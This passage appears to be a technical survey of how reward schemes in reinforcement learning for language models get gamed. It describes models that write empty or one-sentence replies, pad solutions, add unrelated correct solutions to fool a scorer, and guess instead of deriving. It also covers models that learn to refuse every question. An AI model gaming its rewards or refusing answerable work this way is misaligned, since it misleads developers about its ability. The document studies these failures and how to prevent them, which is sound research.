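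The mixed reward's five-point lead on Qwen2.5-Math-7B is weaker evidence than it looks, because 4.5 of those points come from one competition test, AMC23. The mixed reward scored 82.5% on that test and the outcome reward 60.0%, a difference of nine questions out of 40. The leads on the other two models, 3.8 and 2.7 points, are spread more evenly across tests.

The mixed reward kept training stable, a better result than one would expect from a break-even rate of 90%. One possible reason is that the models could already solve between 61% and 72% of MATH-500, a standard sample of MATH questions, before training, so their attempts failed less often than a weaker model's would.

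The balance between the rewards also matters. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores for Qwen2.5-7B, training collapsed at update 365. Only a few updates earlier, the model had begun to produce long, highly repetitive chains that still ended in right answers. Withholding the outcome reward from these chains didn't help much, because the model began to repeat itself in different words, which the repetition detector missed.

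### One true sentence, then nothing

In a later study, *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) used the same training code and the minimum rule but reached different conclusions about both the empty replies and the checked answers. They compared two scorers built from the same language model and example solutions. One learned from human labels for each step. The other used no human labels and learned from the probabilities that the language model itself gave to each step being right or wrong. They ran each training set-up three times.

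With the human-labelled scorer, all three models eventually wrote empty or very short replies, which the scorer gave a reward of about 0.65. Checking a tenth of the answers didn't prevent this, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B collapsed earlier with the checks than without them. So the 10% remedy doesn't reliably transfer between scorers.

With the unsupervised scorer, the two mathematics models completed their training without any sign of collapse. This is a clear counterexample, at least over 532 updates, to Cheng and colleagues' conclusion that step scores alone would inevitably lead to collapse. The larger model scored 82.9% on MATH-500, compared with 80.1% when it trained on outcome rewards.

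Qwen2.5-7B, a general model, did collapse under the unsupervised scorer, after about 100 updates. It began to write one correct opening sentence and stop. Gadetsky and colleagues print six examples, with scores from 0.94 to 0.99:

- Asked for a coefficient of a parabola through two given points, the model wrote that it would start by using those points, and repeated them.
- Asked to solve an equation between two fractions, it mentioned cross-multiplication and copied out the equation.
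- Asked about an inequality, it announced that it would isolate one term and then repeated the inequality.
- For a question about triangles, it quoted the general rule that two sides together must be longer than the third.
- The remaining two replies do some work. One splits an absolute-value equation into its two cases, and the other writes out a number in base $n$ as a polynomial.

The first three are evasive summaries in the strict sense, and they fit the proposed explanation well. Each sentence is almost certain to be right, so it scores close to the maximum, and continuing could only lower the minimum score. The behaviour persisted for the rest of training, even when checked answers were added for a tenth of the problems.

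The form of the failure seems to depend on the labels. When Gadetsky and colleagues trained a new scorer by ordinary supervised learning on the unsupervised scorer's labels, Qwen2.5-7B stopped writing empty replies and instead wrote complete solutions as one long step. The printed example reaches the right answer, so a developer might not notice this kind of gaming from the model's accuracy.

### Changing the weight or taking an average

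Developers can also phase out step scores during training. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a video-editing agent that gets process rewards for behaviour such as inspecting images and reflecting on its work. Late in training, it kept calling tools to gather evidence but often stopped before committing to a result. After update 30, its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. When the weight of the process reward instead shrank to zero between updates 20 and 30, the agent averaged 0.568 across three types of task, compared with 0.559 when trained on the outcome reward alone.

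This resembles planning without solving, but the cause may be different. The paper suggests that the agent used up its limited number of interactions on the rewarded behaviour, which could happen even if it never learned that finishing is risky.

A more direct repair is to penalise particular tricks. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that policies often "farm" partial credit by repeating early steps. In its reward for one calculus problem, a right answer earns 1 regardless of the step scores. Any other chain earns credit for its steps, minus 0.3 if it goes in circles and 0.5 if it ends without an answer in the required format, but never less than zero. A looping chain that would have earned 0.4 for its steps therefore gets 0.1, or nothing if it also gives no answer.

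Models can also exploit an average of the step scores, though averaging looks like a simpler way to stop long chains from winning. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) tested a reward in *ScalePRM* that gave 40% weight to the share of correct steps and 60% to the scorer's overall verdict. The policy split simple operations into many tiny steps. If a chain has two correct steps and one wrong step, its share of correct steps is 67%, and adding seven trivial correct steps raises it to 90%. This reward had the lowest accuracy of the four they compared.

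Another of their rewards divided each step's score by the number of steps, and without a further penalty the policy put its whole solution into one step. Rahman and colleagues got better results by using the step verdicts only to decide which tokens an update should affect. This avoided penalizing correct steps in failed chains or rewarding incorrect steps in successful ones. Average accuracy on three tests was 44.0%, compared with 41.1% when every token got the same credit from the scorer's overall verdict. But this method also needed a penalty to stop the policy from increasing the number of steps.

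### Penalising from the first error onward

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, use the scorer only to find the first wrong step in chains whose final answer is wrong, instead of adding up its scores. Every token in a chain with a right answer gets a credit of 1. In a chain with a wrong answer, the tokens before the first error get 0.5 and those from the error onward get 0. The algorithm then subtracts the average credit of the group's chains, so the text from the error onward loses probability while the correct start can keep or gain it.

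Failed chains contain useful work. Of 3,000 failed chains from training, 88% had at least one correct step before the first error, and the correct start made up 34% of the steps on average. Liu and colleagues also let a model continue from such starts on 30 competition problems. On eight problems, all 32 complete attempts had failed but at least one continuation succeeded. This comparison favours the continuations, though, because the model wrote 32 for every failed chain, or up to 1,024 per problem.

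The scorer doesn't have to be exact. On test solutions with wrong answers, it placed the error at the right step 63% of the time. It placed the error too early 25% of the time, which only withholds some credit, and too late 7% of the time, which would have rewarded a mistake.

The table shows average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks. Since the method also drops GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the fairest comparison is with GRPO without that division.

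| Model | Before training | GRPO | GRPO without the division | GRPO with averaged step scores | Credit up to the first error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 20.2% | 33.7% | 34.0% | 31.8% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 16.8% | 36.6% | 37.0% | 35.2% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 37.1% | 42.9% | 43.3% | 39.8% | 44.8% |

The new credit rule added between 1.0 and 1.5 points, while mixing in the average step score made every model worse than plain GRPO. Accuracy for the smaller base model was almost the same with partial credits of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, but at 0.9 it fell to 33.0%, below GRPO. At that level, a failed chain with a long correct start gets nearly as much credit as a correct solution.

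A correct start can also consist of restatement. Imagine a group with no right answers, containing a failed attempt that is correct for its first quarter and a summary whose only error is the guess in its last tenth. Their average credits are 0.125 and 0.45, so the group's average is about 0.29. Nine-tenths of the summary then has an advantage of +0.21, while the attempt at the hard step has −0.29. (If the scorer finds no error in a chain with a wrong answer, the whole chain gets zero.)

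Liu and colleagues did observe a related problem, which they call step inflation. The policy could earn credit for more of its text by splitting a faulty step into many small ones, so that correct material no longer shared a step with the error. In one example, the model took 26 steps on a problem that a later version solved in four. Several of the 26 only repeat what the question gives, and two state the same fact. But the chain also reaches the right answer, so the model padded its solution rather than avoiding the problem.

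Their remedy gives no credit for the last part of the correct start, a stretch as long as the prompt. This kept the number of steps stable and raised average accuracy for the smaller base model from 34.4% to 35.4%. It should also discourage short summaries, because a restatement no longer than the prompt now earns nothing. However, a short but useful first step also loses its credit. The researchers acknowledge that they chose this length because it worked best in their tests, and that the method still depends on the model labelling its own steps.

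They also prove that rewarding correct starts can make hard problems far easier to learn. In their model, a solution takes $H$ steps with two options at each, and only one path leads to the answer. Ignoring constants and logarithms, an outcome reward needs at least $2^H/H$ samples, while their reward needs about $H$. For 20 steps, that is roughly 52,000 samples compared with 20. But every step in this model is either on the path to the answer or a mistake, so the proof doesn't cover a policy that can write true sentences without getting closer to the answer.

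## Steps that are true and add nothing

A scorer that checks only whether a step is true has to accept a restatement of the question, however often the model repeats it. Making the scorer more accurate doesn't help, because a restatement contains no error to find. Developers also need to test whether a step adds anything.

### Checking each sentence against a passage

*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in reading comprehension, where models answer a question about a passage. Small models often misreport the passage in their reasoning and still answer correctly, so an outcome reward can reinforce the misreporting. After GRPO training with an outcome reward, the passage supported 81.8% of Qwen3-1.7B's answers, down from 90.1%.

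The researchers therefore used a checking model, HHEM-2.1, to compare every sentence of the reasoning with the passage. If the final answer is wrong, every token in the chain gets −1. If the answer is right, each sentence gets +1 when the passage supports it and −1 when it doesn't.

In a successful chain, a sentence copied from the passage almost always gets +1, while an inference gets +1 only if the checker accepts it. Training with these scores produced sentences that were "correct yet provide no information gain".

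In one printed chain, the model is asked, "Which film has the director born earlier, Wild City or Codine?" It names the two directors, describes their careers, and then repeats their names many times. It says more than a dozen times that one fact "aligns" with another. Both birth dates, 1921 and 1955, appear in the chain, but the model never compares them. It concludes that the directors are Henri Colpi and Ringo Lam, without choosing a film.

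This is an evasive summary several hundred words long, but it could still earn reward. The question has two possible answers, so a guess is right half the time, and every true sentence before a right guess earns +1.

### The information-gain penalty

To discourage such sentences, Nie and colleagues subtract a penalty from true sentences that resemble earlier ones. An embedding model, which converts text into lists of numbers so that similar meanings get similar numbers, finds the most similar earlier sentence. The paper calls that sentence the anchor. The penalty for sentence $j$ is

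$$R_{\text{inf}} = \lambda L_j$$

where $L_j$ is the number of sentences so far, including $j$, that have the same anchor and a similarity to it above a threshold $\alpha$. The main runs use $\lambda = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 0.9$. The first sentence to revisit a point therefore earns 0.8 instead of 1, the second earns 0.6, and the fifth and all later ones earn nothing. This penalty can't push a true sentence below zero.

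The method also penalizes repeated phrases to discourage empty text, and it uses resampling to replace bad steps. In resampling, the software cuts a chain at its first unsupported sentence, and the model continues from the correct text before the cut.

The researchers trained three small models on 8,000 questions that require combining facts from several passages. The table shows the average results of one of these models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on five reading datasets. Accuracy here means word overlap with the reference answer.

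| Training | Answers the passage supports | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2% | 44.9% |
| Outcome reward only | 77.3% | 38.7% |
| Full method | 79.8% | 62.3% |
| Without the information-gain penalty | 77.9% | 61.1% |
| Without the repeated-phrase penalty | 74.1% | 54.7% |
| Without resampling | 67.2% | 54.3% |

The information-gain penalty made the smallest difference of the three parts. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts, accuracy was slightly higher without it, at 67.4% compared with 67.0%. The results are also sensitive to the penalty's strength, $\lambda$. With two other values of $\lambda$, the passage supported 76.8% and 75.3% of answers, both lower than with no penalty.

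Resampling mattered far more than penalizing restatement. It gives the model a second attempt at the step that went wrong, and the new continuation earned a higher reward than the original in 83% of cases. The penalty makes restating less rewarding, but it gives the model no practice at the hard step.

### What a similarity penalty misses

The penalty compares a sentence only with earlier sentences in the chain, so copying a sentence from the passage for the first time does not trigger it. A model could restate a 30-sentence passage from beginning to end and still get full credit. In a mathematics problem, the first restatement of the question would also go unpenalized.

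A paraphrase also avoids the penalty if its similarity to the original is below 0.9. Closer paraphrases can keep the penalty low if the wording drifts so that each new version most resembles the one just before it. Every version then has a different anchor, so the count never rises above one and each sentence still earns 0.8.

Even a fully penalised restatement can be safer than an inference. In a chain that ends in a right answer, an inference that the checker accepts with probability $q$ earns $2q - 1$ on average. It beats a restatement worth 0.8 only if $q$ is above 90%, and a restatement worth nothing only if $q$ is above 50%. Every sentence loses its credit if the answer is wrong, which discourages leaving out the inference, because the chain then has to end in a guess. This protection is weak when the question has two options, because a guess is right about half the time.

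The group average can weaken the penalty further. The algorithm subtracts the average reward of all tokens in the group, which is negative when most of the answers are wrong. A worthless sentence in the one successful chain then has a positive advantage, so the update makes it more likely.

The opposite error is to penalise a sentence that the solution needs. "64 rolls remain at noon" and "32 rolls remain at closing" have nearly the same wording, but the second is the hard step of the bakery problem. A model may also need to repeat an earlier result just before using it, especially in a long chain. Nie and colleagues reduced this risk by counting only sentences with the same anchor. Their first version counted every similar earlier sentence and gave a higher penalty in 71% of the penalised chains longer than 500 tokens.

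A language model could judge repetition by meaning instead of using a similarity threshold. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes models trained to write critiques that match those of human reviewers. Models rewarded for how many of the human points they covered wrote too many critiques. A reward that also counted precision led them to repeat identical critiques late in training. The developers then told the judging model to check first whether the same argument appeared more than once. Such a judge could catch paraphrases without penalizing a needed recap, but it is another learned model that a policy might exploit.

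### From 19 steps to 39

Models also padded their solutions in the ScalePRM experiments when part of the reward was the share of correct steps. Rahman and colleagues show two solutions from one such run to the same problem, which asks for the sum of all bases above 9 in which 17 divides 97.

After 80 updates, the model solved the problem in 19 steps, and after 270 updates it took 39. The later solution takes ten steps to get where the earlier one got in three. The model uses one of those ten to state that the problem must first be understood, and another to explain that $17_b$ is a number in base $b$. Both solutions reach the right answer, 70, so the later one is still a complete attempt, with padding added.

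If the scorer accepted every step, the padding did not raise the reward here, because the share of correct steps was already 100%. In a solution with one wrong step, going from 19 steps to 39 raises the step part of the reward only from 0.379 to 0.390. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so even that difference can determine the update when all 16 solutions in a group get the same overall verdict. The model may have learned to pad its solutions on problems it failed, then done the same on problems it could solve.

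Longer solutions also made the scorer less reliable. It marked few of their steps as wrong, so even Rahman and colleagues' best method needed a penalty on the number of steps.

Dropping the step share and using only the scorer's overall verdict led to another exploit. The model attempted the given problem, failed, and then added a correct solution to an unrelated problem. In the example, the question is how many minutes a walk takes, and the correct answer is 204. The model answers 2.5, then correctly multiplies a small matrix by −1/2. The scorer gives the response a perfect reward of 1.

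With the two scorers that checked individual steps, the model reached this perfect reward within 50 to 100 updates, while its accuracy on the test problems fell almost to zero. With a scorer trained to judge only the final answer, this did not happen until about update 400. Every line of the added solution can be true, so checking its steps more carefully would not have helped.

A format rule stopped this exploit. A response gets no reward unless it has exactly one answer section and one boxed result, with no text after the answer. Under this rule, a model trained on the scorer's overall verdicts averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for a model trained on checked answers. The scorer wrote out its reasons before each verdict, and the average was 44.1% when it did not.

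The rule works because the added solution was easy to recognise by its position. A restatement inside the solution has no such marker, so it would pass.

### Tying each step to the final answer

Another approach is to change what a step score means. In *Linking Process to Outcome*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025) first trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with no checked answers, using two existing kinds of step scorer, one that rated each step separately and one that had learned to rank steps. With both, the reward rose while accuracy fell, and the responses grew longer until they were almost entirely repetition.

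One printed response concerns 900 residents who own various items. The model restates the problem by defining a set for each item and copying the counts from the question. It doesn't attempt the hard step, which is combining the counts, and instead starts repeating an unrelated instruction about finding the values of a function.

In the other printed response, the model gets further before it starts to loop. Asked for the sum of nine terms of a sequence, it derives the equation that determines the answer, makes an arithmetic mistake, and then begins repeating itself. So the model didn't always repeat itself instead of doing the hard step. A reward for each additional correct-looking line explains both examples.

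Zhang and colleagues' alternative, Conditional Reward Modeling, estimates $h_t$, the chance that step $t$ puts the right answer out of reach, given that all earlier steps were sound. The reward for the step is $r_t = \log(1 - h_t)$. Over a chain of $T$ steps, the rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t = \log \prod_{t=1}^{T} (1 - h_t) = \log S_T$$

where $S_T$ is the estimated probability that the whole chain leads to the right answer. The scorer learns from solutions with known outcomes. Its training raises $S_T$ for solutions that end correctly, lowers it for the others, and places the drop at the first wrong step.

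No step can now score above zero. If a restatement has a 1% chance of ruining the solution, it scores −0.01, and 50 copies lower the total by 0.5. A scorer that gave each copy 0.98 would have raised the total by 49. Adding up step scores rewarded planning without solving in Cheng and colleagues' runs, but it doesn't here because the sum has a fixed meaning.

The table gives the average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, calculated from the paper's individual scores.

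| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Separate step scores | 36.9% |
| Ranked step scores | 36.6% |
| Checked final answers | 43.7% |
| Conditional step scores | 48.5% |
| Conditional step scores and checked answers | 49.7% |

The model trained on conditional scores didn't become repetitive. Its lead over the model trained on checked answers shrinks from 4.9 points to 3.2 without the 2024 AIME, where it solved 13 of 30 problems and the other model solved 9.

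Whether this reward favours attempts over summaries depends on how well the scorer judges a guess. If it detects wrong guesses as easily as wrong calculations, an attempt earns more than a summary whenever it succeeds more often than the guess. But suppose the scorer can't distinguish correct unsupported guesses from wrong ones, and gives each a 25% chance of being right. If it gives correct attempts 90% and wrong ones 1%, an attempt must succeed 72% of the time to earn as much as a summary, the same as under the log-probability reward in the two-choice example.

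Stopping early might also earn a higher reward, as under the minimum rule. Zhang and colleagues observed something like this when they took the logarithm of the ordinary step scores. Responses became much shorter, and average accuracy was about 35%. With the conditional scorer, responses stayed long, probably because training on final outcomes made it give lower scores to chains that don't reach an answer.

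One result doesn't fit this explanation. When the researchers kept the conditional scorer but removed the logarithm, every step received a positive reward of $1 - h_t$. That should have encouraged more steps, but responses also got shorter in this case, and accuracy averaged 36.8%.

### Credit only for new progress

A scorer can also measure directly whether a step brings the answer closer. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, use such a measure in SWAP, a method for shortening overlong reasoning. After each step, the software calculates $\ell_k$, the average log probability per token that the model gives to the known answer. The credit for step $k$ is

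$$\Delta_k = \max\left(0,\ \ell_k - \max_{j<k} \ell_j\right)$$

where $\ell_0$ is the value before any reasoning. A step earns credit only if it makes the answer more probable than it was at any earlier point.

Here is the bakery problem again, with invented probabilities. The answer is 8, and the model makes a mistake and then corrects it.

| Step | Probability of 8 | Change in log probability | Credit |
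|---|---|---|---|
| (Question only) | 0.20 | | |
| A third of 96 is 32, so 64 rolls remain at noon. | 0.45 | +0.81 | 0.81 |
| The bakery baked 96 rolls and has sold a third of them. | 0.44 | −0.02 | 0 |
| Half of 96 is 48, so 16 rolls remain. | 0.02 | −3.09 | 0 |
| No, half of the 64 is 32, so 32 rolls remain. | 0.85 | +3.75 | 0.64 |
| 32 ÷ 4 = 8. | 0.98 | +0.14 | 0.14 |

The restatement scores zero because the model already had that information, and repeating it in any wording would also score zero. The correction scores 0.64 instead of 3.75 because it gets no credit for undoing the damage from the previous line. This means a model can't raise its score by making mistakes and then fixing them.

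A restatement can still earn a small reward if it helps the model use the facts. In the two-choice example, the summary raised the answer's probability from 0.20 to 0.25, which earns a one-time reward of 0.22. But a failed attempt is no longer penalized, so the break-even success rate falls from 72% to 0.22/1.50, or about 15%.

The wrong step in the table earns zero, the same as the restatement, so step credit doesn't penalize mistakes. SWAP penalizes them in two other ways. An outcome reward lowers the probability of the whole chain if the final answer is wrong, and step credits count only in chains that end correctly. A summary followed by a wrong guess is therefore treated the same as a failed attempt.

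The second part is a length penalty for chains longer than the median correct one. Each step's share is proportional to $\exp(-g_k/\tau)$, where $g_k$ is the change in log probability from the previous step and $\tau$ controls how uneven the shares are, so the steps with the smallest gains take most of the penalty. With $\tau = 1$, the wrong step in the table takes 90% of the penalty and the restatement takes 4%. If the chain is 50% longer than the median, the wrong step loses 0.45 and the restatement loses 0.02. In an overlong chain, a mistake is therefore penalized far more than a restatement, even if the model later corrects the mistake.

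The models still improved. On six benchmarks in mathematics, science and coding, SWAP cut the average response of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B from 9,988 tokens to 4,367 and raised its accuracy from 42.3% to 46.5%. Training on the step credits alone, without the outcome reward, lowered accuracy to 40.9%. Training on both, with no length penalty, raised accuracy to 45.7%.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the credits identify useful steps. They took 570 correct chains, deleted one late step from each, and let the model finish again. Accuracy fell by 11.6 percentage points when the deleted step had high credit, 5.5 when it was chosen at random, and 1.3 when it had low credit. Most low-credit steps were therefore dispensable, at least late in chains that had already succeeded.

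A second test gives a less clear result for hard problems. Where the model had less than a 25% chance of finishing correctly, adding a high-credit step raised that chance by 29 points, but adding a low-credit step also raised it by 14. Part of this rise may be due to chance, because each success rate comes from only 16 samples. Some low-credit steps may also have helped later progress without immediately making the answer more likely. SWAP partly accounts for this by giving each token a share of the credit of later steps.

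The bakery table also divides the reasoning into smaller steps than SWAP does. SWAP's steps are blocks of about 350 tokens, so a sentence that only restates the question usually falls in the same block as a neighboring calculation and gets the same credit. When the researchers scored single sentences instead, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 86.5% to 79.3%.

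## Final-answer rewards: what happens when a wrong answer costs more than no answer

When only the final answer is rewarded, true sentences in the reasoning get no credit, so restating the question doesn't by itself increase the reward. Whether avoiding a hard step does depends on how a wrong answer is scored compared with no answer.

The plainest version gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A failed attempt then costs nothing compared with giving up, so attempting pays at any success rate above zero. (If the alternative is a summary that ends in a guess, the attempt has to beat the guess.)

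### Where trying is free

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, trained two models with this reward on NaturalQuestions, a set of short factual questions. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 32.5% of the test questions. Afterwards it never declined, and its right answers rose from 23.0% to 37.0%, but its wrong answers also rose, from 44.5% to 63.0%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had declined only 6.0% of the questions, also stopped declining, and its right answers rose from 38.7% to 56.3%.

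When every rollout in a group fails, the model learns nothing from this reward. That wastes computation, but it also avoids training the model to stop attempting the problem. A log-probability reward would still reinforce the highest-scoring failed rollout, which may be a summary.

Not penalizing wrong answers can encourage guessing, though. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied solutions that replace the derivation a problem is testing with a search, a guess or a check of a remembered answer. Their detector flagged 2.2% of solutions on easy problems, 28.3% on competition problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. In one case the model wrote, "I will bet on a small solution I missed", then proposed a candidate and checked it.

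Ren and colleagues conjecture that training on final answers produces this habit, because guessing and checking always beats giving up under such a reward. They did not test this by training a model, but one of their experiments is consistent with it. On a set of hard problems, they forbade shortcuts and let models say that they could not solve a problem rigorously. The strictest prompt raised refusals from 0% to 22.5% and cut accuracy from 41.5% to 33.3%. The share of problems solved without a shortcut fell much less, from 34.7% to 31.3%.

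So the models had often guessed when they could have declined. But the standard prompt asked for a final answer and didn't offer the option to decline, so the prompt rather than training could explain the guessing. The latest GPT and Gemini models in the study also took fewer shortcuts than their predecessors, so more training doesn't seem to make shortcuts more common.

A guess followed by a check is not an evasive summary, because the guess can be wrong and the check can show that it is. But the model still hasn't attempted the hard derivation.

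### Putting a price on mistakes

Developers who want fewer wrong guesses can add a third reward level. In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), a method called Reinforced Hesitation gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and $-\lambda$ for a wrong answer. If an answer is right with probability $q$, answering earns more than declining when

$$q - \lambda(1-q) > 0, \quad\text{or}\quad q > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

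This is the earlier break-even formula with $g = 1$, $l = \lambda$ and $s = 0$. The paper suggests $\lambda = 1$ for homework help and $\lambda = 100$ for medical diagnosis, which put the break-even success rate at 50% and 99%. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that each value gives only one balance between answering and declining. Reinforced Hesitation therefore trains a separate model for each value.

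Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, ran the closest thing to a dose-response test. They used GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on factual questions from CRAG, with retrieved documents provided. They varied the reward for declining to answer, but always gave 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Only the gaps between the three rewards matter, so each setting corresponds to a value of $\lambda$.

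| Reward for declining | Equivalent $\lambda$ | Break-even success rate | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | | | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| −1 | 0 | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 1/3 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 3 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Each increase in the relative penalty for a wrong answer led to more refusals, fewer wrong answers and fewer right ones. Going from the first setting to the second reduced wrong answers by 12.6 percentage points and right answers by 2.6, so about 17% of the answers the model withheld would have been right. That figure was 13% for the next increase, but 63% for the last.

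These figures roughly match what the break-even rates predict. Raising the bar from 0% to 25% should remove answers with less than a 25% chance of being right, raising it from 25% to 50% should remove those with a 25% to 50% chance, and raising it from 50% to 75% should remove those with a 50% to 75% chance. The first and last figures fall inside these ranges, but the middle one is below its range. These are net changes between separate training runs, so they show only roughly which answers the model dropped.

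### The starting success rate matters too

If break-even explains the refusals, the same penalty should have different effects on models with different success rates. Both Wei and colleagues and Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with $\lambda = 1$. The table orders their results by each model's accuracy before training, counting only the questions it answered.

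| Model and questions | Success rate when answering, before training | Declined after training | Right, before → after | Wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, CRAG with documents | 56% | 32% | 49.0% → 50.4% | 38.4% → 17.3% |
| Llama, CRAG with documents | 53% | 24% | 48.8% → 56.6% | 43.5% → 19.4% |
| Llama, CRAG without documents | 47% | 45% | 40.1% → 38.7% | 44.5% → 16.3% |
| Llama, NaturalQuestions | 41% | 54% | 38.7% → 34.9% | 55.3% → 11.5% |
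| Qwen, CRAG without documents | 39% | 66% | 30.6% → 24.9% | 48.1% → 8.7% |
| Qwen, NaturalQuestions | 34% | 83% | 23.0% → 11.9% | 44.5% → 5.1% |

The share of right answers rose only in the two cases where the model started above 50% correct, the break-even rate for this penalty, and fell in the other four. The lower the starting rate, the more often the models declined to answer, with one small exception among the highest rates.

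This is good evidence that the incentive works as the two-choice model predicts, but not that all those refusals were mistakes. A model with perfect judgement would also decline more often on harder questions. It would even give up some right answers, because with this penalty it should decline a question it has a 40% chance of getting right.

*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) reports a similar threshold for bluffing, on tasks built with the logic language Datalog. Honesty broke down near a payoff ratio of $1/p$, where $p$ is the success rate before training. At that ratio, an honest attempt has the same expected reward as a bluff. In some runs just below the threshold, honesty collapsed and then recovered as the success rate improved, much as the second policy in the earlier simulation stopped summarising.

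### What the penalty buys

When Llama was given documents, its wrong answers on CRAG fell from 39.5% without the penalty to 19.4% with it, while its right answers fell by 3.7 points. The model with the penalty is therefore better if a wrong answer does at least a fifth as much harm as a right answer does good. In medicine or law, a confident mistake can do far more harm than that, so the model with the penalty is clearly the better choice.

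The penalty helped most on a subset of questions that almost no method could answer. The model trained without it got nearly all of them wrong, while the model trained with it got 15.5% wrong and declined to answer the other 84.5%.

The penalty turned some errors into refusals, but it also led the model to answer more questions correctly, which learning only to avoid risk would not have done. On questions that name the candidate answers, such as which of two things is larger, right answers rose from 49.5% before training to 68.9%, and wrong ones fell from 39.8% to 16.5%.

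The caution also did not spread to arithmetic. On the GSM8K word problems, which were not part of the training, Llama's accuracy rose slightly from 83.0% to 84.6%, and the model declined only 2.7% of the problems. Wei and colleagues also tried supervised training, with "I don't know" as the target answer for questions beyond the model's knowledge. This was far more damaging than training with rewards, and the resulting model declined 91.3% of the GSM8K problems.

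Gao and colleagues found more spillover on BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks. After training on NaturalQuestions with the same penalty, Llama declined to answer 28.1% of these tasks, and the share it answered correctly fell from 64.3% to 53.4%.

### The abstention trap

The penalty can also make a model stop answering altogether. Gao and colleagues repeated the training with batches of 64, 128 and 256. Accuracy dropped early in all three runs, and with batches of 64 the model soon declined every question. All rollouts then earned the same reward, so learning stopped. Gao and colleagues call this the "abstention trap".

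They trace it to groups that contain only wrong answers and refusals, which were the most common kind of group that affected how often the model refuses. In a group with seven wrong answers and one refusal, the average reward is −7/8 when $\lambda = 1$, so the refusal has an advantage of +7/8. Under the 0/1 reward, the same group would have had no effect.

If the algorithm divides by the standard deviation, a smaller penalty doesn't weaken this push. The refusal's advantage is about 2.65 whether the penalty for a mistake is 1 or 0.01, because the division cancels the size of the penalty. The size matters only in groups that also contain a right answer. Right answers are scarce early in training, so a mild penalty can then push the model towards refusing almost as strongly as a severe one does.

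Declining is the better choice when the model can't answer a question, but the habit does harm when it spreads to questions the model could answer or learn to answer.

KARL, the method that Gao and colleagues propose, bases the reward on whether any rollout in the group is right. If one is, right answers earn 1, while wrong answers and refusals lose 1. If none is, refusals earn 1 and wrong answers lose 1. This moves the break-even success rate. If seven other rollouts attempt the question, a refusal earns 1 only when all seven fail, so refusing has a higher expected reward than attempting only when the success rate is below about 20%.

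That protection weakens as more rollouts refuse. If only one other rollout attempts the question, the break-even point returns to 50%, and if none does, refusing always earns 1. This may be why the new reward, used alone on Llama, did little better than the fixed penalty, with 50.0% refusals and 36.0% right answers.

Gao and colleagues therefore use the plain 0/1 reward for half of the questions at first, and later use the new reward for all of them. The table shows the results for Llama on NaturalQuestions.

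| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| 0/1 reward | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0.0% |
| Fixed penalty, $\lambda = 1$ | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| KARL, first stage only | 50.6% | 31.4% | 18.0% |
| KARL, both stages | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |
| KARL, first stage with 0/1 rewards only | 55.5% | 44.5% | 0.0% |

With both stages, the model's share of right answers was 7.8 points higher than under the fixed penalty, and its share of wrong answers was 5.2 points higher. In the last row, the model collapsed in the opposite direction and never declined after a first stage with only 0/1 rewards, so the second stage had no refusals to reinforce. In the same way, a policy that always summarises can lose the habit of attempting the problem, because training has no attempts to reinforce.

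### Other ways to limit refusals

*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains agents that search for information, and controls their refusal rate across each batch. The reward for declining starts at one minus the estimated chance of success, and falls to as low as −1 if the batch contains more refusals than those estimates imply. If the average chance of success is 60%, for example, the expected refusal rate is 40%. Declining would therefore become less rewarding as the agents drifted towards always refusing, which is the opposite of what happens in the trap.

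*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) describes UCPO, a method that removes the cause more directly. UCPO gives zero advantage to every rollout in a group unless the group contains both right and wrong answers, so groups with only failures and refusals can't push the policy towards declining. But the model also gets no direct training to decline questions it always gets wrong, where refusals would be most useful.

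*TIAR* (2026) objects that under the usual penalty, attempting and declining break even at a 50% success rate for every question. Its reward for declining depends on how often the group's attempts succeed: 1 if they all fail, 0 if half succeed and −1 if they all succeed. This strengthens the incentive to decline below 50% and to attempt above it, but the break-even point stays at 50%, where both options still earn 0 on average.

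If developers know which questions have no answer, they can score those questions separately. *Abstain-R1* (2026) penalises refusals on answerable questions. On unanswerable ones, it gives a reward of 0.3 for declining and another 0.7 for correctly explaining what is missing. To earn most of the reward for declining, the model therefore has to attempt an explanation that could be wrong.

### Attempting first and declining later

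These refusal rates can't show whether a chain of thought skipped the hard step. A model that works through a problem and declines because the result looks doubtful gets the same reward as one that restates the question and declines at once.

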